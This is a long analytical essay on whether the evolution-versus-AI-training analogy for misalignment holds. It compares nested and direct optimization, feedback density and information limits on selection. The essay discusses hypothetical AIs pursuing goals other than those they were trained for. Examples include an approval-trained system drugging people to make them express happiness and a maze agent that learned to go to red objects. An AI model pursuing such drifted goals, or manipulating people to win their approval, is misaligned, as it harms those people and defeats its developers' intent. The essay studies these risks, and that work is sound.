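# Does the comparison between evolution and AI training fail because evolution worked indirectly and on sparse feedback?

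## How human values came apart from genetic fitness, and what that is said to show about AI

The argument from evolution is a long-running one in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Natural selection shaped humans by a single standard, how well their genes spread, yet they came to care about food, sex, friendship, music and their children, often at the expense of spreading their genes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly expect that developers will train an AI system hard for one thing and that it will come to want another.

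Critics answer that selection and AI training differ in two ways. Selection acted on genomes, which set up a brain that then learns for itself, while AI training directly changes the numbers that produce a system's behaviour. Selection also depended on little more than who left descendants, while training can correct an AI system on nearly every word it produces. How much these differences weaken the argument depends on what it claims, and its defenders have made stronger and weaker claims, sometimes within one paragraph.

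### Fitness, and organisms that do not pursue it

Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism spreads copies of its genes, through its own offspring and through those of its relatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* simplifies this to an individual's own reproductive output plus that of her kin, with each relative's output weighted by how closely they are related to her.

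The kin term explains why selection can favour self-sacrifice. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the relative gains and *r* is the relatedness between them. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so a gene that leads its bearer to give up one child so that a sister can raise three more will spread, since ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1. It would not spread if the sacrifice were for a first cousin, because *r* is then one eighth and ⅛ × 3 is less than 1.

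An organism can have high fitness without trying to. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that individual organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", which the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* presents as a central principle of evolutionary biology. An adaptation is an inherited trait that spread because it helped earlier bearers reproduce. Selection makes some genes more common in the next generation, and those genes build traits that worked, on average, in the conditions where earlier generations lived. Selection cannot adjust what one animal does in one situation, so the animal executes those traits whether or not they still work. Calling a trait an adaptation is therefore a claim about its past. Symons's *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) applies this strictly. It counts a trait as an adaptation only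 if the trait's advantage over its alternatives helped cause its spread, regardless of how many offspring an individual happens to produce.

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why evolution gave people any motive besides fitness, when a human brain can work out which actions lead to more descendants. Much of the answer is that nobody had the idea of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. Before then, people couldn't aim at fitness because they had no concept of it, but hunger could still motivate them to eat.

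*Drift from fitness* here means the gap between what humans want and what would most spread their genes. It is unrelated to genetic drift, which is random change in gene frequencies.

### Sweet taste and contraception

Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* uses the sense of taste as an example. For ancestors who lived near starvation, sugar and fat were the scarcest important foods. Those who liked the taste ate more of them and left more descendants, and over thousands of generations the genes for liking it became universal. Selection favoured getting calories, but the trait that spread was a sensor on the tongue connected to the brain's learning machinery, which makes a person who has eaten something sweet want more things like it. The desire is for the taste, not for calories or descendants. Sugar has since become cheap, and ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt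 than any ancestral food, so people who follow the old desire now damage their health by overeating.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a purer case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the sweetener sucralose (recounted in AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). Sucralose satisfies the desire for sweetness without supplying the energy that made the desire useful. The example shows only that the desire is for sweetness rather than energy. It does not show that the desire now leaves people with fewer descendants, and where calories are in surplus, a diet drink may well be good for the person drinking it.

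Selection favoured genes for sexual desire because desire led to intercourse and intercourse led to children. People mostly want the sex itself, along with closeness and, for many, a family of some size. Cheap and reliable contraception then let them have sex without pregnancy, and they adopted it on a vast scale. Only its low price and reliability were new. Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, points out in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that condom-like devices go back at least 5,000 years and that many premodern peoples knew herbal methods.

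Life & Letters (2025), a University of Texas magazine, reports that the world average birth rate fell from about six children per woman in the 1800s to around five in the 1950s and 2.3 now, and that two thirds of people live in countries where it is below two. These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that human values have drifted from genetic fitness. The decline started well before the contraceptive pill, and parents who have fewer children may set them up better, which can lead to more descendants later. Sperm banks are a cleaner test. They have to pay their donors, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the book, but a man who wanted above all to spread his genes could do so there at almost no cost and would gladly pay for the chance.

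Wanting children is the human desire closest to wanting genetic fitness. The supplement also discusses this case, describing a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, gives immunity to every illness and leaves the personality unchanged. It predicts that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have the treatment, even though it would be a total loss by the standard of genetic fitness. This prediction is a guess, but it seems a good one.

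### How gradient descent trains a network

A neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes in numbers that represent a piece of text or an image, multiplies and adds them in many layers, and outputs more numbers. In a language model, the output gives a probability for each word that might come next. The weights are the adjustable numbers used in the multiplications, and they determine what the network does. A current system has billions of them.

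Training starts from random weights and useless output. In the cycle that AI Frontiers describes, the network receives an input and produces an output, and then every weight shifts slightly, according to whether it raised or lowered the probability of the right answer. Gradient descent is the rule for that shift. Let *L* be the error on an example. For a language model, *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next, so a probability of 0.1 means an error of about 2.3 and a probability of 0.5 an error of about 0.7. Calculus yields, for each weight *w*, the slope ∂*L*/∂*w*, which is how fast the error rises as that weight rises. The update is then

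new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that keeps each step short. The minus sign moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. A computer does this for all the weights at once and repeats it an enormous number of times.

Many tasks have no single right answer to compare the system's output with. For these, developers score the output by asking people whether they approve of it or by running a pass-or-fail test, and they call the score a reward. Training on reward makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward is used to calculate changes to the network's weights, but this calculation doesn't require the network to represent the reward, let alone have it as a goal.

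Developers choose the examples, the error measure and the scores, and the procedure finds weights that perform well on them. Nobody writes a goal into the network by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares call this growing an AI rather than crafting one. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes them as writing that gradient descent produces AIs "without any human needing to understand the cognitions that grow inside".

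### The argument, strong and modest

Yudkowsky gave a compact version of the argument in 2022, as item 16 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He and Soares built chapter 4 of their book, "You Don't Get What You Train For", around the same comparison. Set out as premises, it runs like this:

1. Natural selection shaped the human lineage by one simple standard, inclusive genetic fitness, over a very large number of generations.
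2. The minds that resulted do not aim at fitness. They want things that went together with fitness in ancestral conditions, such as sweetness, sex and the company of their children.
3. When human abilities grew and conditions changed, people pursued those things in ways that no longer served fitness.
4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters. It keeps whatever scores well in training, and it does not install the standard of scoring as the system's goal.
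5. A very capable AI will act in conditions far from those of its training, with options it never had there.
6. Such an AI will therefore probably want something other than what its developers trained it for, and will pursue it in ways they would not accept.

In the book's example, as AI Frontiers retells it, developers train a system to win people's approval. Once the system has more power over its surroundings, it discovers that drugging people is the best way to make them express happiness. Soares described the pattern behind such cases on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became large after a technological upgrade.

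These premises can support a strong claim or a modest one. The strong claim is a forecast that AIs will drift from what their developers trained them for, because humans drifted from fitness. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a post critical of the argument, summarizes it as a question: if evolution optimized people purely for reproduction and they are still happy to wear condoms, why should the training of language models go any better? The modest claim is only that selecting for X need not produce something that wants X, with humans as the counterexample.

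Item 16 contains both the strong and the modest form of the claim. Yudkowsky asserts the strong form when he writes that he sees deep theoretical reasons to expect the human outcome again. But he uses the point to refute proposals that assume enough optimization on a simple standard yields a system with exactly that standard as its goal, and the modest form is sufficient for that.

The human case can serve as a counterexample, but a single case is poor support for a forecast. Yudkowsky also gives a mechanism, in item 21 of *AGI Ruin*. A system with a mistaken belief makes wrong predictions, which lower its score, so training corrects the belief. A system with the wrong goal may behave just as well as one with the right goal throughout training, which leaves training nothing to correct. He therefore expects abilities to carry over to new conditions better than goals do, under both natural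 selection and gradient descent. Human history illustrates this mechanism if it is sound, but without it the forecast is an extrapolation from one case.

The modest form of the argument gives no reason to doubt that developers can often get what they train for. In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a pessimist announces that he has just disproved the expectation that training on a reward produces a mind that pursues that reward. The optimist immediately agrees that the expectation is dumb, but she still thinks developers can often train for X and get X, depending on what X is and how they train.

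### Did humans fail by evolution's own measure?

Cannell disputes the premise that human values diverged from genetic fitness. In *Evolution Solved Alignment* he takes the number of copies of the genes that define humans as evolution's measure, sets the score of a typical great ape species at 1, and puts the human score above 10,000. He adds that if rising intelligence commonly led species to stop reproducing, there should be ruins left by intelligent species that died out this way, and he knows of none. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with a critic who writes as TekhneMakre, he also argues that a brain running on 20 watts would fail miserably if it tried to reason its way to fitness, and that human desires, a complicated set of proxies for fitness, work better. TekhneMakre disputes Cannell's measure, because selection within a species favors genes that become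 more common *relative to their rivals*, which can happen even as total numbers fall. In an example from the comments on Cannell's essay, gene A gives its carriers slightly more offspring while every copy of it slightly lowers everyone's number of offspring, and gene B does the reverse. Gene A takes over, even if the species dies out as a result. By that standard, the population boom brought by farming and medicine is not the kind of success that selection favors, because it multiplied nearly all human genes together.

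A more damaging reply is that even if Cannell's numbers are right, reproductive success so far does not show that people want fitness. People build technology for their own reasons, and the power it brings also leads, for a time, to more copies of human DNA. What people want is clearer when they have a choice. TekhneMakre notes that very many people who could raise children have sex while avoiding pregnancy, and that few men are interested in donating sperm. Cannell cites exceptions, including men who have committed felonies to father more children by donation. TekhneMakre accepts some of these as real but calls them rare. Cannell himself allows that selection did not make individual humans aim at fitness in all cases, but he finds this uninteresting because he thinks the result for the species is what counts. The premise about human minds therefore still holds. His numbers bear on the conclusion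 instead, because they suggest that minds can want things other than what they were selected for, for a long time, without ruining the outcome by the standard of selection. TekhneMakre also conceded a point, and came to doubt that evolution has a utility function, a ranking of outcomes that it works to bring about, with which humans could be misaligned. The argument does not need one, only the claim that a process selected hard for one thing and produced minds that pursue others.

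### The step from selection to gradient descent

The strong form therefore depends on the premise that gradient descent resembles natural selection in the ways that matter. Yudkowsky predicted that readers would object that "gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck". He answered that they were giving great weight to other evidence and little to the one observed case in which an outer optimization process produced general intelligence. He also roughly estimated that humans were some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise before they diverged from genetic fitness, when contraception and much else arrived in one burst. He took this as a warning that good behaviour from early AI systems would be weak reassurance if they followed the same course.

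But human values may have drifted from genetic fitness because of features of evolution that AI training lacks. Human history is a single case, so it cannot show by itself which features caused the drift. Davis's optimist attributes it to sparse feedback. The only feedback from selection was which genes became common, so the drives that happened to be simplest in ancestral conditions won out. AI developers, on this view, can provide as much correction as they like.

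## The two differences: what is optimized, and how much feedback it gets

Selection shaped the brain indirectly, through the genome, and it got sparse feedback. These are separate explanations of the drift from fitness, because either can occur without the other.

### Nested and direct optimization

A genome shapes a person's desires indirectly. It builds a brain with some initial wiring, rules by which experience changes that wiring, and a set of events that the brain treats as rewarding, such as tasting something sweet. The brain then learns for decades. *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023) describes this in machine learning terms as selection acting on a network's architecture, starting parameters and learning rule. AI developers choose all three themselves, and the learning rule they choose is gradient descent.

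Mathematicians call the evolutionary arrangement bi-level, or nested, optimization. An outer loop adjusts the settings of an inner learning process and judges it by its results:

outer loop: choose *g* to maximize *F*(*w*\*(*g*))

inner loop: *w*\*(*g*) is the *w* that maximizes *R*(*w*, *g*)

Here *g* is the genome, and *w* is the state of the brain, meaning the strengths of all its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. *R*(*w*, *g*) is the reward that a brain in state *w* collects as it acts, with the genome settling what counts as rewarding. *w*\*(*g*) is the state that a brain built by *g* reaches by learning from its own rewards. *F* is the inclusive genetic fitness that results from how a brain in that state behaves. Direct training has only one line:

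choose *w* to minimize *L*(*w*)

where *w* now stands for the weights of a neural network and *L* for its error on the training data.

The nested version simplifies a good deal. Real learning never finds the best possible *w*, people with the same genome learn different things from different lives, and fitness depends on the body as well as the brain. But adding these details would not bring *F* into the inner loop. If everything varies smoothly, the chain rule of calculus gives

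d*F*/d*g* = ∂*F*/∂*w* × d*w*\*/d*g*

The term ∂*F*/∂*w* is how much fitness would change if a particular synapse were slightly stronger. Someone who knew it for every synapse could correct a brain directly, but no biological process computes it or acts on it. Selection affects later brains only through d*w*\*/d*g*, the effect of a change in the genome on what a brain learns.

Suppose a man learns to love ice cream, and this ruins his health and leaves him with fewer children. He came to love it because it scored well on *R*, and the loss in *F* did nothing to weaken the habit. Selection can respond only in later generations, if genomes that build a weaker taste for sugar become more common. In direct training, when an output raises *L*, the next update changes the weights that produced it.

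A nested process can therefore produce two mismatches. The rewards in *R* can differ from *F*, as when a sweet taste is rewarding whether or not it leads to more descendants. The brain can also value something other than its rewards, as when someone loves a particular person and not just the pleasure of her company. Direct training has no separate *R* between the outer standard and the learner, but low error on the training data still doesn't determine what a network would pursue in new conditions, the gap Yudkowsky described in item 21 of *AGI Ruin*.

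How much the nesting matters depends on how much brains learn. If an animal learned nothing, its genes would fix its *w*\*, and selection would adjust its behaviour almost directly, although the genes would encode that behaviour awkwardly. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who answered CuriousApe11, thinks it is basically correct that evolution mostly designed a within-lifetime learning algorithm. He adds that another school, including Steven Pinker, Tooby and Cosmides, gives such learning a smaller role, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school.

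Nesting also has an advantage. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that selection can try out alternative ways of building an organism, while gradient descent only sets the parameters of a fixed architecture.

### Three senses of dense feedback

Feedback density depends on how often a learner is corrected, how many bits of information each correction contains, and how precisely the correction identifies which output was wrong.

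The frequency of feedback is the easiest to compare. A human generation takes 20 to 25 years, so the two million years in which the human brain grew fastest contain only about 80,000 to 100,000 rounds of selection. In pretraining, the phase in which a language model learns to predict text, the model gets a correction for every token (a word or a piece of one), and developers use trillions of tokens.

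A bit is the information that halves the number of possibilities, so learning that an event of probability *p* has happened gives log₂(1/*p*) bits. A pass-or-fail test gives at most one bit on average, and less when the result is predictable. If a system passes 99 per cent of the time, each result gives about 0.08 bits on average. A token can give more than one bit. Seeing the correct token gives 3.3 bits if the model had assigned it a probability of 0.1, and one bit if the model had assigned it 0.5. The error *L* for a language model is the same quantity, but the earlier figures of 2.3 and 0.7 used natural logarithms.

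Feedback also differs in how precisely it identifies what went wrong. A student who gets one grade for a thousand-word essay learns less about how to fix it than a student whose teacher marks each sentence, even if the grade is on a very fine scale. The number of a woman's grandchildren depends on her genes, thousands of decisions and a great deal of luck, but doesn't show which of them mattered. In next-token training, each error is tied to one prediction at one place in the text.

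Selection partly makes up for this imprecision by averaging. Sexual reproduction puts the same gene variant into thousands of bodies with different combinations of other genes, so how common the variant becomes reflects its average effect on reproduction. However, this averaging doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones within a life.

The two loops can also differ in how much feedback they get. A child gets very little information about her genetic fitness, but she feels pain, pleasure and surprise all day. When critics call evolution's feedback sparse, they mean the feedback to the outer loop.

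### What a gradient adds

A gradient can carry very little information about what the developers want, even though it contains a number for every weight. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts gradient descent with natural selection by pointing out that each new batch of tokens yields a slope for each of billions or trillions of parameters. That count makes gradient descent appear to use far more information than selection does.

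Consider a network that makes one long attempt at a task and gets a score *r* of 1 for success or 0 for failure. A standard method of reinforcement learning, which is training on reward, updates the weights by

change in *w* = η × (*r* − *b*) × ∇ log *p*(*a*)

where η is the learning rate, *b* is a baseline such as the average score so far, and *p*(*a*) is the probability that the network gave to the attempt *a* that it made. The symbol ∇ stands for the whole list of slopes, one per weight. With *b* at one half, a success moves the weights to make the attempt more probable and a failure moves them exactly the opposite way. Anyone who knew the network and the attempt could work out both updates before the score arrived. The score only determines which of the two applies, so it supplies at most one bit, even if the update changes a billion weights.

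The same reasoning applies to ordinary text. A gradient is a calculation from the current weights and the training data, so it cannot add information about the goal that they lack. It does show how each weight contributed to the output, so a single bit of feedback can adjust all the weights in a coordinated way. But it cannot show which of the thousand steps in the attempt was the mistake, and the formula above pushes every step in the same direction.

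A network trained by gradient descent on text learns a lot because text contains a lot of information. A batch of a million tokens at one bit each supplies a million bits, whatever the network's size. Most of that information is about language and the world rather than what the developers want the system to care about.

### The size of the genome

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four chemical letters and so holds 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Much of the genome is probably random, and *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) treats 6 billion bits as an upper limit and the real information content as likely far lower.

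Yudkowsky has guessed that 90 per cent of the genome is junk and that a tenth of the rest concerns the wiring of the brain. That leaves 7.5 megabytes, or 60 million bits, to wire about 100 trillion synapses, which is one bit for about every 1.7 million synapses. Both percentages are rough guesses, but even if every base in the genome helped to wire the brain, there would still be only one bit for about every 17,000 synapses.

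The genome is too small to set synapses one by one, so it has to contain general rules for growth and learning, and experience must supply most of the detail. This limit is called the genomic bottleneck. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to explain why humans came to have values such as real friendship.

Direct training has no comparable bottleneck. Gradient descent adjusts all 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024. At 16 bits each, those weights fill 810 gigabytes. The closest equivalent to a genome is the training program, which specifies the architecture, the starting weights and the learning rule, and takes up far less space than the trained weights.

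Another way of estimating the brain's share of the genome gives a similar size. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) starts from an estimated 100 million generations of animals with brains. If selection added a tenth of a bit of brain design per generation, the total would be 10 million bits, or a little over one megabyte. The tenth of a bit per generation is only an illustration, and it rests on a disputed claim about how fast selection can add information.

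### How many bits a generation?

*If Anyone Builds It* states that selection among human ancestors "could only learn a handful of information-theoretic bits per generation", and cites mathematical bounds. The usual argument is that if one offspring in four survives to breed, selection has picked one possibility out of four, which is log₂(4) = 2 bits. Worden gives the limit as log₂(*N*/2), where *N* is the number of offspring per couple, so a couple with eight children, two of whom survive, also gives 2 bits. Yudkowsky's early essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* used sixteen children, which gives 3 bits. He put the actual figure for mammals at roughly one bit, shared among all the genes under selection in the population.

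Even this may be too high, since many deaths are bad luck and have nothing to do with genes. Worden considers a new trait that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20 per cent. Nobody would get all 40 bits by chance, so he splits the trait into ten steps of 4 bits, each worth 2 per cent. One individual in sixteen has the right 4 bits at random. With a 2 per cent advantage, their share of the population takes about 130 generations to grow from a sixteenth to a half. Ten steps take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

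The physicist David MacKay reached a far higher number in 1999. In his model, as Worden describes it, the genome has *G* sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Every generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies. Mutation alone yields up to about one bit per generation, but with sexual recombination the gain is on the order of √*G*.

If *G* sites start out random, the number of good ones varies between individuals with a standard deviation of √*G*/2, which is 5,000 for a hundred million sites. Removing the half of the population with fewer good sites raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 4,000 good sites. If the survivors reproduced by cloning, their offspring would be too alike for the next round of selection to achieve much. Sex reshuffles their genes and restores much of the variation, so the population can gain thousands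 of good sites again in the next generation.

Worden calls the additive assumption absurd. An enzyme pathway fails if any one of its enzymes fails, so fitness there is closer to a product than a sum, and the parts of an eye or a brain must fit together. He also objects that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting. Worden is defending his own earlier limit, and he admits that his proof of it was not rigorous. His criticism of the additive assumption seems right for building a new organ but too strong for adjusting an existing trait. Hledík and colleagues point to genetic studies showing that many traits depend on many sites with small effects, and adding up the effects is a fair approximation for such traits.

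Yudkowsky ran into the same problem when he simulated a sexually reproducing population to check his essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. The results did not match the essay's claims. A reader, Wei Dai, rewrote the program and found that the genome could hold far more information than the essay allowed, and that this amount grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay telling readers to treat his calculation as having failed. He kept the figure of about one bit per generation on empirical grounds, because species do not visibly gain thousands of bits per generation. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, a later account of the dispute, accepts a square-root gain if mating is random and selection is perfect.

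Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes away from what they would be without it. A site with two equally likely variants holds one bit if selection makes one variant certain, but only about 0.0003 bits if selection moves it from 50 to 51 per cent. The information that a population gains in one generation is then at most

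*k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is now the number of individuals in the population, and *k* is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 for asexual reproduction. *C* is the cost of selection, a measure of how unequally individuals reproduce. If a quarter of the population does all the breeding, *C* works out at log₂(4) = 2 bits. So the old limit reappears as the cost, and the new limit multiplies it by *kN*. In a sexual population of 10,000, it comes to 40,000 bits per generation.

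How close a population can get to that ceiling depends on the strength of selection. Gene frequencies change by chance anyway, so weak, steady selection is enough to change where they end up. Very strong selection also drives a gene through the population far faster than it would ever spread by chance, and the extra speed uses up reproductive differences without adding information. Hledík and colleagues found that weak selection can yield up to *N* bits per unit of reproductive difference used, and very strong selection as little as one. They attribute the older, stricter limits to Kimura and Worden's use of deterministic models, which leave out chance.

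Their measure also helps reconcile MacKay with the argument from survivors. In the first generation of his model, 4,000 extra good sites among a hundred million barely change the odds at any one site, and the population gains about half a bit of information. These shifts add up over generations, and as long as they remain small, the information grows with the square of their size. After a hundred generations the total is a few thousand bits, and the population would perfect all hundred million sites in roughly 25,000 generations, an average of about 4,000 bits per generation. One bit is therefore about right for a single round of culling that starts from random genomes, but it does not limit what recombination can accumulate over many rounds.

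Weak selection on many sites can also preserve information efficiently. In one simulation, Hledík and colleagues modeled 40 individuals with a thousand sites that all contributed to a single trait. Selection maintained 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per site, and this required only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. When mutation is frequent relative to population size, their formula for maintenance also contains the inverse square that appeared in the results of Wei Dai's program. Watkins, in *Precision of adaptation*, likewise concludes that sexual evolution can transmit much more information than asexual evolution, and that using this capacity requires a genetic code spread over many sites.

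The "handful of bits" is therefore a reasonable guess about what human evolution achieved, not a proven limit. Our ancestors may have fallen far short of the 40,000-bit ceiling, since much selection only removes new harmful mutations and the sites in a real genome interact. But the supplement presents the figure as settled, even though Yudkowsky's own simulation had failed to confirm it.

### Against trillions of tokens

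After the correction, AI training still gets more information than evolution, but by a smaller margin. *If Anyone Builds It* claims that gradient descent can learn much more from a thousand batches of tokens than selection writes into genes in a thousand generations. At 2 bits per generation, selection gets 2,000 bits. At 10,000 bits per generation, which is MacKay's √*G* for a genome of a hundred million bits, it gets 10 million. A thousand batches of a million tokens each, at one bit per token, supply a billion bits.

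The gap is wider over a full training run. Ten trillion tokens at one bit each provide 10 trillion bits, more than 1,600 times what the human genome could hold if every base counted. This figure measures how much information training provides, not how much the network retains, and it includes some noise that no model could predict. But the gap would remain even if the figure were off by a factor of ten.

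The genomic bottleneck also does not depend on who is right about how quickly selection gathers information, because the genome can hold at most 750 megabytes.

### Natural selection as a kind of gradient descent

Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, showed that despite these differences, a simplified form of natural selection behaves mathematically like stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent is the usual version of gradient descent, and it estimates the slope at each step from a random batch of training examples.

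In his simplest model the genome is a list of continuous numbers, *x*, and *f*(*x*) is its fitness. A parent has two offspring, each with a tiny random mutation that is equally likely to point in any direction. One of them becomes the next parent, and the fitter one has the better chance. A mutation at right angles to the slope of *f* has no effect on those chances, so the sideways changes cancel out on average. An uphill mutation survives more often than its downhill mirror image. The average change is then

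E[Δ*x*] = *c* × ∇*f*(*x*)

where ∇*f* is the direction in which fitness rises fastest and *c* is a positive number. That is a gradient step, uphill on fitness instead of downhill on error.

The proof assumes a fixed fitness function, a continuous genome of fixed length, vanishingly small mutations with no favoured direction, and a population of one or two with no exchange of genes. Sourbut says that none of these assumptions is wholly true of nature. He also sketches a less rigorous version for larger populations, in which sex eventually mixes every mutation through the whole population.

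Sourbut's word "equivalent" is too strong. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from the choice of examples, and an unusual batch can push two related weights together every time. In the simple selection model, the random parts of the changes have no such connection. The length of the step also depends on the selection rule. These discrepancies probably matter little to an argument about where values come from. It matters more that the two processes can share an average direction and still differ enormously in how much they learn per step. With a billion dimensions, a random mutation is almost at right angles to the slope, with typically about one part in 30,000 of its length along it, whereas a network's gradient can be computed for all billion weights from a single example.

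The most important reply is that *x* stands for a genome, so selection follows the slope of *F*(*w*\*(*g*)) with respect to *g*, not a gradient over the contents of a mind. Sourbut largely accepts this. He lists within-lifetime learning among the things his models leave out, and he compares genomes to the settings, reward models and learning schedules that developers choose, rather than to finished minds. His result supports the premise that gradient descent resembles natural selection to the extent that both climb locally towards whatever scores well, but it does not remove the difference that evolution has a separate learning process nested inside it.

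Selection can also train behaviour directly, without nesting. Engineers sometimes train a neural network by mutating its weights at random and keeping the changes that work, a method called neuroevolution. By the same mathematics, if the mutations are small enough, the average step follows the gradient, but here it is the gradient with respect to the weights that produce the behaviour.

AI training can also be nested. In meta-learning, developers train a system to learn well, for instance by adjusting a network's starting weights so that a few more training steps prepare it for a new task. The outer loop gets dense feedback because developers can measure the system's errors on each task in detail and calculate how the starting weights contributed to them. Charlie Steiner, who also answered CuriousApe11, thinks evolution may be a better comparison than human learning if future systems do a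 lot of meta-learning.

| | Sparse feedback | Dense feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | Natural selection of genomes that build learning brains | Meta-learning that adjusts a network's starting weights using detailed errors on each task |
| Direct | Reinforcement learning with one pass-or-fail score for a long attempt | Pretraining a language model to predict each token of a text |

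## The view that the differences remove the reason for the drift

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argues that peculiarities of evolution explain the whole gap between human values and genetic fitness, so the gap is almost no evidence about AI. He first made this argument in a post on how values form. He repeats the conclusion in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), where he calls the gap an "easily predicted consequence" of nested optimization. The sharp left turn is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields while the methods that kept it well behaved stop working. The essay is mostly about abilities, but its reasoning also applies to values.

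"No evidence" is a strong claim, and a little probability theory shows what it requires. Let *D* be the human drift from fitness. Let *H* be the hypothesis that optimizing hard for one standard usually produces minds that want something else, even when the optimization is direct. Learning of *D* multiplies the odds of *H* by

P(*D* | *H*) / P(*D* | not *H*)

If evolution's peculiarities made the drift nearly certain whether or not *H* is true, the drift barely changes the odds of *H*. If the drift was certain under *H* and had only an even chance if *H* is false, it doubles those odds. So Pope has to show that the peculiarities were enough to produce the drift by themselves. He was more cautious in his first post than in the later title, and gave human evolution about 4 per cent of the weight in judging how a mind's values relate to the standard that shaped it.

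### Screening off evolution

One cause screens off an earlier one if, once you know the later cause, the earlier one tells you nothing more about the outcome. Pope applies this to a person's values:

P(values | learning process, reward circuitry, environment, evolution) = P(values | learning process, reward circuitry, environment)

Suppose a laboratory could build an exact copy of a newborn, and both children had the same upbringing. The copy would have no ancestors, but there is no reason to expect it to want different things. Selection influences a person's values only through the learning process and reward circuitry it built. Pope concludes that to understand how training shapes values, we should look at learning within a lifetime, because that is when values form.

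Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, use the same difference against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that selection has much coarser control over motives than gradient descent has over a network. They compare this to the difference between training a network and training a "meta-algorithm" that trains a network. Someone who trains the meta-algorithm and looks only at the final results should expect the network to pick up unpredictable quirks. In their view, this is weak evidence about how predictable a network is to someone who trains it directly and knows the objective and the data.

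Pope's equation is correct, but something like it holds for any process with stages. A network's weights screen off its training, because anyone with the weights and the input can compute the output without knowing where the weights came from. Training still matters because it produced the weights, and selection matters in the same way because it produced the reward circuitry. Screening off helps locate the source of a mismatch, but it doesn't rule one out.

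Direct training has no counterpart to the mismatch between fitness and the brain's rewards, but a system can still learn to pursue something other than what its training rewards. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the example of a system that learns to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so a system that heads for doors and a system that heads for red things both score perfectly. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first goes to a door and the second to a red object. This is a thought experiment, but it involves no genome and no separate inner learner. Gradient descent could adjust every weight in the network and still not favour one system over the other, because they make the same moves in every training maze.

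Direct training also has a gap before the learning starts, between the error measure that developers write down and what they want. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls the match between the two outer alignment. If the error measure leaves out something the developers care about, even full control over the weights will not make up for the omission. Developers still have an advantage over selection, because they can look at what the system learned and change the measure during training.

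A commenter who debated Pope made a related objection, that gradient descent does not adjust a separate part of the network that holds its values. Like evolution, it changes whatever improves the results, regardless of how those results are produced. Pope replied that the important difference is timescale, because values form within a lifetime and selection does not act within one. Each of them is right about a different kind of failure. If a child had been corrected for the effect on her fitness each time she reached for ice cream, the habit might never have formed. But if a system is meant to go to doors and has learned to go to red things instead, a trainer who checks every output will find nothing to correct until a blue door appears in training.

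### The concept that nobody had

Pope's second argument would hold even if selection had full control over the brain. Nothing in an ancestral human's life would have taught her the idea of inclusive genetic fitness. Nobody had the idea, so nobody valued it, and people did not differ in how readily they came to value it. Selection needs differences to work on. For a trait *z* that offspring inherit exactly, the change in its average over one generation is

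Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

where *w* is an individual's number of offspring, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Cov(*w*, *z*) measures how far the two go up and down together. If *z* stands for how much someone values her own genetic fitness, and everyone's *z* is zero, the covariance is zero however unequally people reproduce.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, gave Pope the corresponding point about learning within a lifetime. If rewards work by strengthening the thoughts that led up to them, they can't strengthen thoughts about genetic fitness in a person who never has any. People do learn about fitness today, but their reward circuitry took shape without that knowledge. Pope writes that it would be an enormous coincidence if that circuitry made them value fitness now. He compares it to landing a plane at a particular airport by shaping its fuselage before take-off, without knowing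 where the airport is.

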